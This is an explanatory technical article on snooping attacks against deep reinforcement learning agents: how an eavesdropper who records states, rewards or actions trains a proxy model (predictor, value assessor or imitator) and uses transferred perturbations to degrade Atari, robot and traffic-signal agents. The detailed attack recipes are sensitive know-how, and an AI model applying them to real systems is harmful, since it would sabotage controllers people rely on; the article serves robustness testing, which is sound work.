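# Snooping attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents without querying the victim

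## Agents, altered observations and four levels of eavesdropping

In a snooping attack, an attacker who knows very little about a trained reinforcement learning agent makes it fail by tampering with what it observes. The attacker records some of the signals that pass between the agent and its surroundings, trains a separate model on the recordings, and finds small changes to observations that fool this model. The attacker then makes the same changes to the agent's observations, relying on them to fool the agent too. The attacker never reads the agent's network, submits test inputs to it or practises in the agent's environment.

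Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) named the attack and sorted it into types in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A peer-reviewed version (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) followed at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents. Earlier work assumed that attackers either had a copy of the agent's network or could train their own agents in the same environment for as long as they liked. The second assumption is reasonable for an Atari game that anyone can download, but much less plausible for a company's private system. Inkawhich, Chen and Li studied how much damage an attacker can still do without access to the environment.

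The difficulty is specific to reinforcement learning. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, so someone who wants to imitate it can collect similar pictures and train on them. An agent's training data comes from interacting with an environment, where each new state depends on the previous state and the action the agent chose. Someone without access to the environment therefore lacks the source of that data.

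### The loop between agent and environment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step t, the agent receives a state, sₜ, from the environment and takes an action, aₜ. The environment then returns a reward, rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and the next state, sₜ₊₁. In the Atari game Pong, the state is a picture of the screen, the actions move a paddle up or down or leave it in place, and the reward is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. A single picture does not show which way the ball is moving, so Inkawhich and colleagues stacked the last four frames into one state. They shrank each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

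The agent's policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The agent is trained to collect as much reward as possible over time, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now. The value function V(s) gives the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) gives the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. When the ball in Pong is about to pass the paddle, V falls some steps before the agent receives the −1 reward.

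The snooping experiments attacked two kinds of agent. A deep Q-network (DQN), the method from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how far one update can usefully change them. It also learns a state-value function to make training more stable. The agent under attack, called the victim, has finished training, and its weights, the numbers the network learned, stay fixed during the attack.

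### Altering what the agent sees

An observation perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to a state before the agent sees it. In the usual form, given by Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, the attacker replaces the true state with an altered one within a distance ε of it. The agent sees only the altered state and picks its action from that, but the environment moves on from the true state and returns the true reward. All of the damage therefore comes from the agent's bad choices. In Pong, for example, the attacker cannot move the ball or edit the score, and can only cause the agent to make bad moves, such as going down when the ball is coming in high.

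The distance ε is the perturbation budget, commonly measured with the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the observation. The L2 norm is the total length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. Values of ε under the two norms are on different scales, so readers have to convert between them when comparing published attacks that use different norms.

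An Atari state of 4 × 84 × 84 holds 28,224 numbers, and the square root of 28,224 is 168. Under an L∞ budget the fast gradient method, a one-step attack, pushes every number up or down by the full ε. At ε = 0.03 the total length of the change is therefore 0.03 × 168 = 5.04. Inkawhich and colleagues illustrate just such a perturbation on Pong and set beside it one with an L2 budget of 2.4. The L∞ example is about twice as long as its neighbour. (Strictly, 5.04 is a ceiling, since a pixel to which the attacker's model is wholly indifferent does not move.)

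Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, avoided the mismatch by setting the L2 budget to ε√d, where d is the number of inputs. By that rule, a per-pixel budget of 0.03 corresponds to an L2 budget of 5.04, and an L2 budget of 2.4 corresponds to about 0.014 per pixel, less than four steps on a 255-step grey scale. Changes of equal L2 size can still be distributed very differently. An L2 attacker may concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels, and 2.4 is enough to turn five pixels from black to white while leaving the other 28,219 unchanged.

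The number of frames the attacker may alter also matters. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) alters only the newest frame. A single frame has 7,056 numbers, so a change of 0.03 to each has an L2 length of 2.52, half its length on a stack of four frames. The Pong example printed in the paper measures 0.01 in L∞ and 0.62 in L2, below the single-frame maximum of 0.84 for that L∞ size.

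With full access to the victim's network, Huang and colleagues in many cases cut scores by half or more using a budget of ε = 0.001, a quarter of one grey step. Saving the altered frame as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds away a change that small, leaving the frame identical to the original. An attacker could therefore make the change only after the victim's computer had converted the pixels to decimals.

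### Recording and querying

"Black-box" in this field describes an attacker who cannot look inside the network, but who may or may not be able to run it. An attacker queries the victim by running it on an input of the attacker's choosing to learn its output. Recording the victim at its ordinary work is not a query. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define queries in much the same way in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, where they prepare their attack from recorded demonstrations. They count any evaluation of the attacked policy that the attacker makes while training or searching for a perturbation, but not the victim's normal running.

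Snooping is harder to distinguish from querying once the attack begins. Each altered frame is an input the attacker chose, and an attacker who can read actions will see how the victim reacts to it. An attacker who uses those reactions to tune later perturbations is querying the victim, though slowly; otherwise the attack remains free of queries. For anyone who can both write observations and read actions, the ban on queries is therefore a rule of the test that nothing technical enforces.

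### What the attacker can overhear

An agent and its environment exchange states, actions and rewards. Inkawhich and colleagues define their access levels by which of these signals the attacker can observe, and every level includes states.

| Level | Attacker reads | Hidden signals | What the attacker lacks | Model that the level makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | states | rewards, actions | the victim's goal and its range of moves | psychic: predicts the next state |
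| SR | states, rewards | actions | the victim's range of moves | assessor: predicts discounted future reward |
| SA | states, actions | rewards | the victim's goal | imitator: predicts the victim's action |
| SRA | states, rewards, actions | none | the network and the environment | any of the three, alone or combined |

An SA attacker sees every move the victim makes but no rewards, so it cannot tell winning from losing and does not know what the moves are for. An SR attacker sees rewards but no actions. It can learn which situations bring rewards, but it cannot match moves to changes on the screen, and it does not know what moves exist or how many there are. Neither level therefore ranks above the other by definition.

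An eavesdropper could plausibly intercept only some of an agent's signals, because they can travel over separate channels. Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle with a camera that sends video over a wireless network to a server, where the trained agent decides what the vehicle should do. The agent's commands travel back over a different channel, and rewards may come from a variety of sources. If the operator encrypts the commands but not the video, an eavesdropper near the vehicle gets only the states, which is level S. If a performance log also leaks, the eavesdropper gets rewards as well, which is level SR.

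The literature usually assumes an adversary with more access. In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the test-time adversary observes states, actions and rewards, which amounts to SRA, and lacks only knowledge of how the environment works.

The levels describe which signals an observer receives directly, but the observer may be able to infer others from them. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that the paddle's movement between frames encodes the action behind it, and many Atari screens display the score. So even at level S, the images carry traces of the missing action and reward signals, mixed with other movement. In the submarine game Seaquest, for instance, fish swim across the screen whatever the agent does.

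SR also assumes that there is a reward signal to intercept. A victim with fixed weights doesn't need rewards to choose actions, so rewards are transmitted only if the operator still computes them, perhaps to monitor performance or to resume training later. This problem doesn't arise in Atari, because the game keeps score regardless. On a real system, it is worth checking that rewards are transmitted before spending effort on an SR attacker.

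### Weak at reading, strong at writing

At all four levels, the attacker can change every observation the victim receives, however little it can eavesdrop on. Inkawhich and colleagues mention this assumption in passing and note that all current threat models of this kind include it.

In the vehicle example, a passive listener with an antenna can copy the video. To change it, the attacker has to be in its path, intercept each frame, compute the change and pass the altered frame on before the server acts. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, give three ways to do this in time: predict the next state in advance, act faster than the victim samples its input, or delay the delivery. Their Pong agent received the screen eight times a second, which leaves 125 milliseconds a frame. They also suggest physical methods, such as rearranging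 objects or lighting up particular areas with a laser pointer. These need no position in the network, but they give little of the pixel-by-pixel control that the attacker has in the experiments.

The stack of four frames makes the assumption even stronger. Zhao and colleagues treat earlier frames as history that nobody can modify, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues perturb the whole state, which consists of all four frames. An attacker on the wireless link can alter each frame only once, as it is transmitted, because the server then holds it in memory. To recompute the change to all four frames at every step, the attacker needs access inside the server, at the point where the neural network takes its input. It seems unlikely that an intruder with that access could not read the commands, which leave the same machine.

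The threat model is still useful as a worst case. It is worth knowing if a victim is unharmed even when the attacker has full write access to its input. If the victim is badly harmed, the test shows what happens after an intruder gains control of the input, but how likely an intruder is to gain that control depends on the system.

### What "black-box" attackers have needed

Zhao and colleagues tabulated the access that the best-known early attacks relied on, including the attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017). The table below keeps their four columns. The final column and the bottom row come from the attack papers.

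| Attack | Weights | Architecture | Training algorithm | Training environment | Read from the running victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, variant 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | states |
| Huang and colleagues, variant 2 | no | yes | no | yes | states |
| Behzadan and Munir | no | no | yes | yes | states, actions, rewards |
| Lin and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | states, network outputs |
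| Zhao and colleagues | no | no | no | no | states, actions |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | no | no | no | no | states, with or without rewards and actions |

Both variants from Huang and colleagues use a surrogate agent, which the attacker trains from scratch in the same kind of environment as the victim's. In variant 1 the attacker knows everything about the victim's training except the random numbers it started from. In variant 2 the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or its settings either, but the surrogate still has the victim's architecture because the team used one network design for all its agents. Both attacks require the simulator but no recordings of the victim.

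Behzadan and Munir come closer to eavesdropping. Their attacker knows the format of the victim's input and its reward function, but not its exact architecture, and trains a replica on the states, actions and rewards it observes. Before the attack, however, the attacker also trains another DQN in the game itself, rewarding it for losing, to find out which actions would hurt the victim most. The victim is still learning, and the attack is meant to corrupt what it learns. Zhao and colleagues describe this paper inconsistently. In their text, the attacker periodically samples the victim's parameters and architecture, but in their table it has access to neither. The table is right about the attack, because Behzadan and Munir sampled the victim's network in preliminary tests of whether perturbations work at all, then used a replica for the attack itself.

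Lin and colleagues assume the most privileged attacker of all, although the right side of their row makes the attacker's access look modest. They time their attacks by measuring how strongly the victim's network prefers one action over another. An attacker with the network's weights has little need for the training algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues recorded 500 episodes of a trained agent playing with its random exploration switched off, and used them to train a model to predict its actions. This is an SA attack in the terms of the snooping paper, which is from the same year.

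The label "black-box" has not become more precise since then. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), one black-box attacker trains a model to imitate the victim, as an SA eavesdropper would, but can query the victim's network while doing it. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the black-box attacker knows nothing about the target policy but can interact with the clean environment and build a substitute there. Both attackers would be far stronger than a snooper with the same perturbation budget.

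A claim of "zero queries" can also mislead if it covers only one phase. *SEBA*, by a different team (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack on image-based agents that makes no victim queries while it runs, but training it requires many. A generator network changes each pixel of a frame by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), the victim acts on the altered frame, and the environment returns a reward. From many such trials, a "shadow" model learns to predict how much reward the victim will collect under perturbation, and the generator then learns to lower that prediction. Training took 800,000 victim queries and 160,000 environment queries on simulated-robot tasks, and half as many of each on Atari. On a running task, the attack cut the victim's average reward from 859 to under 2.

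Those queries show how the victim behaves on altered frames, information that no recording of normal operation contains. Training SEBA's shadow model on clean frames instead raised the attacked agent's reward on a walking task from 36 to 118, compared with 944 with no attack. Even this weaker attack ran the victim on altered frames while training the generator, which a snooper cannot do, so 118 is not an estimate of what a snooper would achieve.

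### What to settle before a test

Anyone testing an agent against an eavesdropper, or judging a published test, should first establish which of the three signals the attacker can read and whether the attacker is allowed to keep reading them once the attack has begun.

Published descriptions tend to give little prominence to how much an attacker must record. Inkawhich and colleagues filled a buffer with 100,000 recorded state-label pairs, trained on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated the process up to 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, that comes to about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million pairs. Behzadan and Munir's Pong runs at eight screens a second. At that rate, one buffer takes three and a half hours to record and 53 take more than a week, long enough that an operator may well notice the intruder.

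An attacker on Atari could in principle always use a simulator, so the experimenter has to forbid its use and say so. Fan and colleagues issue no queries and need only 20 recorded episodes per victim, but their attacker also trains in an environment matched to the task, which a snooper cannot do. Testing several stand-in models on the victim and keeping the best one is also forbidden, since that is an indirect way of querying. Zhao and colleagues chose their model's history length by measuring accuracy on a held-out tenth of the recordings, which does not require querying the victim.

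Knowledge of the victim's architecture should be understood to include how its input is preprocessed, as well as which network it uses. Inkawhich and colleagues deliberately gave their imitator and assessor a smaller network than the victims had, but both still received the victim's preprocessed input, with frames converted to grey, shrunk to 84 × 84 and stacked in fours. A snooper who had only the raw colour video would have to guess those steps.

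Finally, attackers with write access can differ in what they alter. They can change the scene in front of the camera, the video on the link or the numbers at the network's input. They can also change one frame or the whole stack, at every step or only occasionally. A budget of 0.03 allows different attacks on the raw video than on the network's input, because shrinking a frame typically averages neighbouring pixels and so removes part of any change that varies from one pixel to the next.

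## Training a stand-in model from overheard signals

The proxy, the model a snooper trains on the recordings, does not have to perform the victim's task. Inkawhich and colleagues based the psychic, the assessor and the imitator on the hypothesis that a network trained on a task related to the victim's will learn to use its input in a similar way, and that this similarity is enough for an attack to transfer.

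### Similar features, similar gradients

A network's loss, J, measures how wrong its output is. The input gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each number in the observation, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. For a four-frame Atari state, the gradient has 28,224 entries. Attackers use it to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken. If a Pong agent chooses its moves based on the ball's position, the entries for pixels around the ball should be large. A model that predicts who wins the next point also needs the ball's position, so its gradient should be large there too.

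Inkawhich and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a search for the proxy M that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖ ∇ₓJ_M(θ_M, xᵢ, yᵢ) − c · ∇ₓJ_T(θ_T, xᵢ, zᵢ) ‖

- xᵢ is one of N observations over which the formula takes an average.
- J_M and θ_M are the proxy's loss and weights, and yᵢ is the correct answer to the proxy's task, such as the frame that really came next.
- J_T and θ_T are the loss and weights of the victim (T for "target"). zᵢ is the action the victim itself rates highest, which stands in for a correct answer because reinforcement learning supplies none.
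- c is an unknown scaling constant. It allows the two gradients to differ in size as long as they have the same shape.

The attacker can compute the first gradient but not the second, which requires the victim's weights. An attacker who had those weights would not need a proxy, because they could attack the victim directly. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore call the formula a theoretical representation. In practice, the attacker uses judgement to pick a task, trains the proxy on it in the ordinary way, and hopes the gradients match.

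The formula also fails if c can take any value, because with c at zero, a proxy that gives the same output for every frame has a gradient of zero everywhere and scores perfectly. A better measure is the cosine of the angle between the victim's gradient g and the proxy's gradient ĝ, which *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives from first principles. A small change δ to the input raises the victim's loss by about δ · g. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker's best change according to the proxy is ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖, which raises the victim's loss by about ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖. An attacker with full access could raise it by about ε‖g‖. The ratio of these two increases is the cosine. At 1 the proxy is as good as the victim's own network, at 0 it is useless, and below 0 the perturbation lowers the victim's loss.

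Under an L∞ budget, the one-step attack uses only the signs of the proxy's gradient. The equivalent ratio is the share of pixels where the signs of the proxy's and victim's gradients agree minus the share where they disagree, with each pixel weighted by the size of the victim's gradient there. If the signs agree on 55% of the weight, the ratio is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

A proxy's gradient can be useful even when its cosine with the victim's gradient is small. In 28,224 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/168, or 0.006, with any given gradient, and is as likely to help the victim as to harm it. A proxy with a cosine of 0.1 would be about 17 times as effective, to a first approximation, although the two gradients would be almost perpendicular. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image classifiers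 were nearly orthogonal, even though perturbations transferred between the models. That result rules out closely matching gradients but is consistent with slight alignment spread over many pixels.

The derivation also holds only near the original input. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested whether gradient alignment explains which pictures are helped or hurt by resizing during an attack on an image classifier. Alignment at the unaltered picture had practically no association with the outcome for individual pictures, while alignment averaged over all ten steps of the attack had a weak but consistent association. The starting point matters more for a snooper's one-step attack, but with a large enough budget, even a single step leaves the region where the approximation is good.

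A rival explanation for transfer is based on decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a classifier switches from one answer to another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the boundaries of two models tend to lie closer to each other than to the data, so a perturbation that crosses one is likely to cross the other. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that attacks don't need boundaries to be this close. Their next-frame predictor outputs a picture and has no boundary between actions, yet its perturbations still fool agents. In image classification, *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained models to have gradients unlike a reference model's, and attacks transferred less well as the gradients diverged. This suggests that gradient similarity is a cause of transfer, at least between classifiers. It may also explain transfer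 from a frame predictor to a game-playing agent, but the snooping experiments support that mainly by showing that the attacks succeed.

### The assessor: learning from rewards

The assessor, the proxy for level SR, estimates the victim's value function, V(s).

To make the training labels, the attacker records every state and reward until the episode ends, then works backwards to compute each state's return. The return of the last state is the reward that followed it. The return of each earlier state is the reward that followed it plus γ times the return of the next state. Suppose the rewards in an episode are 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, and the attacker sets γ at 0.9. The last return is −1, the one before it is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the one before that is 1 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0.19.

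| Step | Reward that follows | Discounted return | Standardised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.190 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.900 | −1.13 |
| 5 | −1 | −1.000 | −1.31 |

The last column is each return minus the mean (−0.277), divided by the standard deviation (0.551). Standardising keeps the labels in a similar range whether a game awards single points or hundreds, so the same training settings can be used across games. There is a drawback if the attacker standardises each episode separately, as the description by Inkawhich and colleagues suggests. The labels in every episode then average zero, however well the victim played, and the same state can receive a high label in a poor episode and a low one in a good episode.

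The assessor trains by regression on these labels with the Huber loss. For an error e between prediction and label, the loss is usually ½e² when |e| is at most 1 and |e| − ½ when it is larger. An error of 3 gives a loss of 2.5, compared with 4.5 for half the squared error, so a few extreme returns affect training less. The assessor uses the small network from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with a single output instead of one per action.

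The attacker has to choose a discount factor γ without knowing the victim's, and this choice determines how heavily the assessor weights future rewards. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only 0.5% at γ = 0.9. If the system runs continuously, without episodes, the attacker can cut off the sum of discounted rewards. At γ = 0.99, the sum can stop at 500 steps, where a reward keeps less than 1% of its weight.

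Inkawhich and colleagues give two reasons to expect the assessor's features to match the victim's. First, rewards shaped the victim's policy. Second, a DQN victim computes something very close to the assessor's output, since the value of the action it picks, Q(s, a), is its estimate of V(s). PPO learns a policy directly, but they argue that it also learns to judge states implicitly because its policy aims at high return.

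The argument has a gap, because an agent chooses an action by comparing it with the others. If three moves in a state are worth 10.0, 10.1 and 10.0, a perturbation that lowers all three by 5 ruins the estimate of V but doesn't change the choice. To flip the choice, a perturbation has to shift one value relative to another by only slightly more than 0.1, and the assessor has no output that corresponds to such a difference. In Pong, the state is very bad once the ball has passed the paddle, but no move can change that.

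Even as a plain regression problem, the task is hard. Most steps in Pong bring no reward, so the labels depend on events dozens of steps away. Suppose that from some position the victim wins the next point 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time, always 50 steps later. At γ = 0.99, and ignoring later points, each label is +0.61 or −0.61, while the true value is 0.12. Estimating that value with a standard error of 0.05 would take the average of about 140 visits to the position, and a recording may never contain the same screen twice. Later points add more noise. In the worked example, the state just before the winning point has a return of only 0.19 because the victim lost a point two steps afterwards. In Pong, that later point would belong to a new rally, whose outcome could not be predicted from the earlier screen.

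Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that this sparsity and variance explain why the assessor generally needs a larger perturbation budget than the imitator to do the same damage. They cite evidence from image classification that more accurate models yield more transferable perturbations. Their results are also consistent with another explanation, that the assessor does worse because it learns values rather than choices. More recordings would help with noisy labels but would not teach the assessor to compare moves.

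A skilled victim also makes the data worse. If it never loses a point, the recording contains no −1 rewards, and the assessor learns only to predict how soon the next win will come.

An SR attacker can get less noisy labels by training the assessor to predict the next reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next state, as a DQN does with action values. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's actions to do this. Randomness in distant rewards no longer affects each label directly, though errors in the assessor's early estimates do. Inkawhich and colleagues used full returns. Anyone measuring how much leaked rewards harm an agent should try both kinds of label, because a weak result with full returns may be due more to the labels than to the attacker's level of access.

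### The psychic: learning from states alone

The one thing an attacker at level S can always check a prediction against is the next state. The psychic takes the current state and predicts that. Earlier work had shown that networks can predict Atari frames accurately when they receive both the current state and the player's action. The snooper cannot supply the action, so the psychic approximates an average over the actions the victim might take:

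psychic(sₜ) ≈ E[sₜ₊₁ | sₜ], with aₜ drawn from the victim's policy

Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of the possible next frames. If the victim moves its paddle up on 70% of visits to a state and down on 30%, the best prediction shows a fairly bright paddle above and a faint one below. If the victim always makes the same move in a given state, as a DQN does once random exploration is turned off, the prediction can be sharp, but only if the prediction network has learned what determines the move.

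The psychic can work because the paddle's movement reveals the victim's action. A network that predicts the paddle's position well has implicitly learned part of the victim's policy, without action labels such as "up" or "down" or any information about the game's rewards.

The psychic's loss counts every pixel. In Seaquest, the psychic can therefore lower its loss by predicting the fish too, and a large shoal can contribute more to the loss than the small submarine. As a result, the psychic's gradient only partly resembles the victim's, and the rest comes from predicting the scenery.

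Breakout has little such scenery, and there the psychic's attacks roughly matched the imitator's. The player's paddle is the only object on Breakout's screen that any player controls, so the hard part of predicting the next frame is predicting the victim's action. Inkawhich and colleagues instead attribute the result to Breakout being deterministic, unlike games such as Pong with its computer-controlled paddle. Determinism is probably not the relevant difference, because Pong's ball and opponent also move deterministically. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes their movements as fully deterministic. To guess how exposed a system is at level S, an evaluator could ask how much of the visible movement the agent itself causes.

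A recent attack on teams of agents resembles the psychic. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) assume an attacker who reads and alters the agents' observations but sees neither actions nor rewards. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searches for small changes to the observations that make these predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents no longer agree on, for example, which enemy is weakest. Across 22 tasks, this attack often matched or beat one based on an imitator, although it did worse when agents saw only their immediate surroundings and their observations had little in common.

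This attack does not need the gradient-matching hypothesis. The prediction error measures disagreement within the team, which is the harm the attacker wants to cause, so the network does not have to resemble a policy. A single agent has no teammates to contradict, so a snooper attacking one has to rely on transfer, which is less direct. The SEBA attack of Huang and colleagues combines a value model with a model that predicts how the environment develops, much like an assessor and a psychic, but it trains them by querying the victim.

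### The imitator: learning from actions

An attacker who observes both states and actions can train an imitator to learn the victim's policy itself. The imitator is a classifier that takes a state and outputs a probability for each action, and it is trained to predict the action the victim took. Inkawhich and colleagues used the same small network as for the assessor and trained it with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the victim's action. If the victim's actions were continuous, such as a steering angle, the imitator would predict a number instead.

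This proxy is the most direct of the three. Its labels are exact and arrive at every step, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for rewards, and background details matter only if the victim responds to them. The attacker also doesn't need to know what an action does, since "action 3" is enough as a label.

Zhao and colleagues built a more complex imitator that also uses the victim's history. Its three input branches process past observations, past actions and the current observation. The two history branches use long short-term memory layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and convolutional layers process the images in Atari games. The network adds the branches' outputs and predicts either the next action or the next ten. The team tried history lengths of up to 50 steps, training each version for five passes instead of the full 500, and kept the most accurate. The accuracies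 below are for DQN victims.

| Game | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions | Steps of history (one action / ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% | 50 / 50 |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% | 10 / 5 |
| Pong | 97% | 97% | 2 / 10 |

CartPole is a simple task in which the agent uses four measurements to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The figures show that an outsider can predict a trained agent's actions very well. They show less clearly how well the model captures the agent's use of the screen, because the model also receives the victim's past actions, and an agent that often repeats actions is easy to predict from those alone. A perturbation changes only the current frame, so accuracy that comes from the action history doesn't help the attack.

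The proxy's accuracy also holds only for ordinary play. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks weakened as an episode went on, and suggested that the disturbed victim drifts into states the recordings never covered. A successful attack therefore tends to make the proxy less accurate. The same problem is well known in imitation learning, where a copy's small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations in which it makes larger errors. The recordings also show only the moves the victim prefers, so the attacker learns little about how the victim would rank the alternatives.

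An imitator can mispredict the victim fairly often and still support an effective attack. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) shows this on a simulated junction in Cologne, where the victim was a PPO controller that read queue lengths and waiting times for eight lanes and chose among eight signal phases. The attacker recorded two episodes, seeing only the two lanes of its own approach and the phase the controller chose. Its imitator predicted the phase with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.99 for an imitator that saw all eight lanes. When the attacker reported up to ten phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 with the weaker imitator and 16.7 with the better one. At twenty vehicles, the waits were 27.2 and 26.7 seconds.

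This result does not show that a poor imitator is generally good enough, because the attacker could only add vehicles to its own queue and so knew in advance which direction of change would help. A rule with no model, which always reported the longest permitted queue, did at least as much damage, with waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds. On an Atari screen, the attacker has to find the right direction in which to change 28,224 numbers, and it has only the proxy to find it with.

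### Imitating values as well as actions

An imitator that learned how the victim ranks all its actions would be more useful than one that learned only its first choices. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tried to train such an imitator with Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, a method designed for agents that start by watching an expert. Their attacker records states, actions and rewards, so it has SRA access. It also has a replica of the environment, which a snooper lacks.

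The method trains a Q-network on several losses at once. Two of them push the action values to agree with the recorded rewards, looking one step and ten steps ahead. Another is a margin loss:

maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the expert took, and l is zero for that action and a positive margin for every other (0.8 in the experiments). The loss reaches zero only when the expert's action scores at least 0.8 higher than any alternative. Without this loss, nothing in training would push the network to give low values to actions that never appear in the recording. A last term keeps the weights small.

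Behzadan and Hsu recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of CartPole agents trained by DQN, PPO and A2C, another method that learns a policy and a value function together. After training the imitations, they computed one-step perturbations with a step size of 0.01 and counted how often these also changed the original agent's action. The table gives the average number of times this happened in a 500-step episode.

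| Observations recorded | DQN victim | A2C victim | PPO victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

The perturbations transferred better to every victim when the attacker had recorded more, and the improvement was largest for DQN. At best, they changed the victim's action on about a third of steps. This count depends on both how often the attacker found a perturbation that fooled the imitation and how often that perturbation also fooled the victim, so either could make it low. Behzadan and Hsu also give no count for random changes of the same size. Such changes could also alter the action, because CartPole has only two actions and a small change can easily switch the choice of an agent that is nearly indifferent between them.

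A separate attack used the imitated values to pick the worst action in each state and a trained adversary to decide when to force it. The adversary needed only 6 to 11 interventions per episode to eliminate nearly all of the victim's reward. This result assumes that every perturbation produces exactly the action the attacker wants, so it tests the imitated values and the timing but not whether perturbations transfer to the victim.

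The main obstacle to treating these results as snooping is that the imitations, after learning from the recordings, kept training in a replica of the environment. This training ran for 100,000 steps, 20 times the length of the largest recording and 100 times that of the smallest. A snooper could learn from the recordings alone, using the margin loss and the recorded rewards, but the table doesn't show how well that would work.

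### How long the attacker has to listen

Inkawhich and colleagues used 2.5 million training iterations, which implies about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million recorded steps. Recording that many steps would take more than a week at eight screens a second, the rate in Behzadan and Munir's Pong, but many Atari agents act faster. The console draws 60 frames a second, and agents commonly choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. At that rate, 5.3 million steps take a little over four days of uninterrupted play.

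The estimate assumes 15 decisions a second, since the snooping paper gives no frame rate, and entirely new recordings in each buffer. The most important assumption is that an "iteration" means one update on a batch of 64, which is the usual meaning in machine learning. If it means one recorded step, the total is 2.5 million steps, or just under two days. If it means one training example, a single buffer is more than enough and takes less than two hours. A tester reproducing the attack should report the number of distinct recorded steps to avoid this ambiguity.

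Storage is no obstacle. A shrunken grey frame takes up 7,056 bytes, so 5.3 million of them fit in about 38 gigabytes.

The experiment used four days of recordings, but the minimum may be much lower. Andam and colleagues varied their recordings from 1,000 to 100,000 steps and found that 1,000 were enough for strong attacks and that more did not consistently help. But their agents' observations had between 15 and 351 numbers each, and CartPole's have four. A network that reads pixels must first learn what a ball or a submarine looks like, which presumably takes more data. A curve of damage against recording time would be far more useful to an operator than one figure from the end of training, because it would show how soon after a leak begins the recordings become dangerous.

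### Comparing what the models attend to

To check whether the proxies use the same features as the victim, Inkawhich and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a frame that most affect a network's output. They used the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which blurs a small patch of the newest frame, runs the network again and records half the squared change in its outputs. Repeating this for patches five pixels apart gives a map of the whole frame. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, so the map is bright there if the network relies on that position. Greydanus and colleagues preferred this method to plotting the raw gradient, which is hard for people to interpret.

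On a frame from Seaquest, a surrogate agent trained in the game had a map very similar to the victim's. The imitator's map was the closest among the proxies. The assessor's map was weaker on the submarine and stronger on the objects around it, which are the source of future rewards. The psychic's map covered everything that moves, including the submarine, fish and divers. The proxies' order of similarity to the victim fits the general strength of their attacks, with the imitator ahead.

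Work on other agents supports the finding about the assessor. Greydanus and colleagues studied agents that produce action scores and a value estimate from the same network, and found that the two outputs generally depend on very different regions of the screen. In Breakout, the action scores depended on the ball and paddle, while the value estimate depended on the corner of the wall where the agent was about to break through. The two outputs share every layer but the last. So a proxy could extract the same features as the victim and still have a differently shaped gradient, because its final layer weights those features differently. The hypothesis treats matching features and matching gradients as the same thing, but an assessor may well match the victim's features without matching its gradient.

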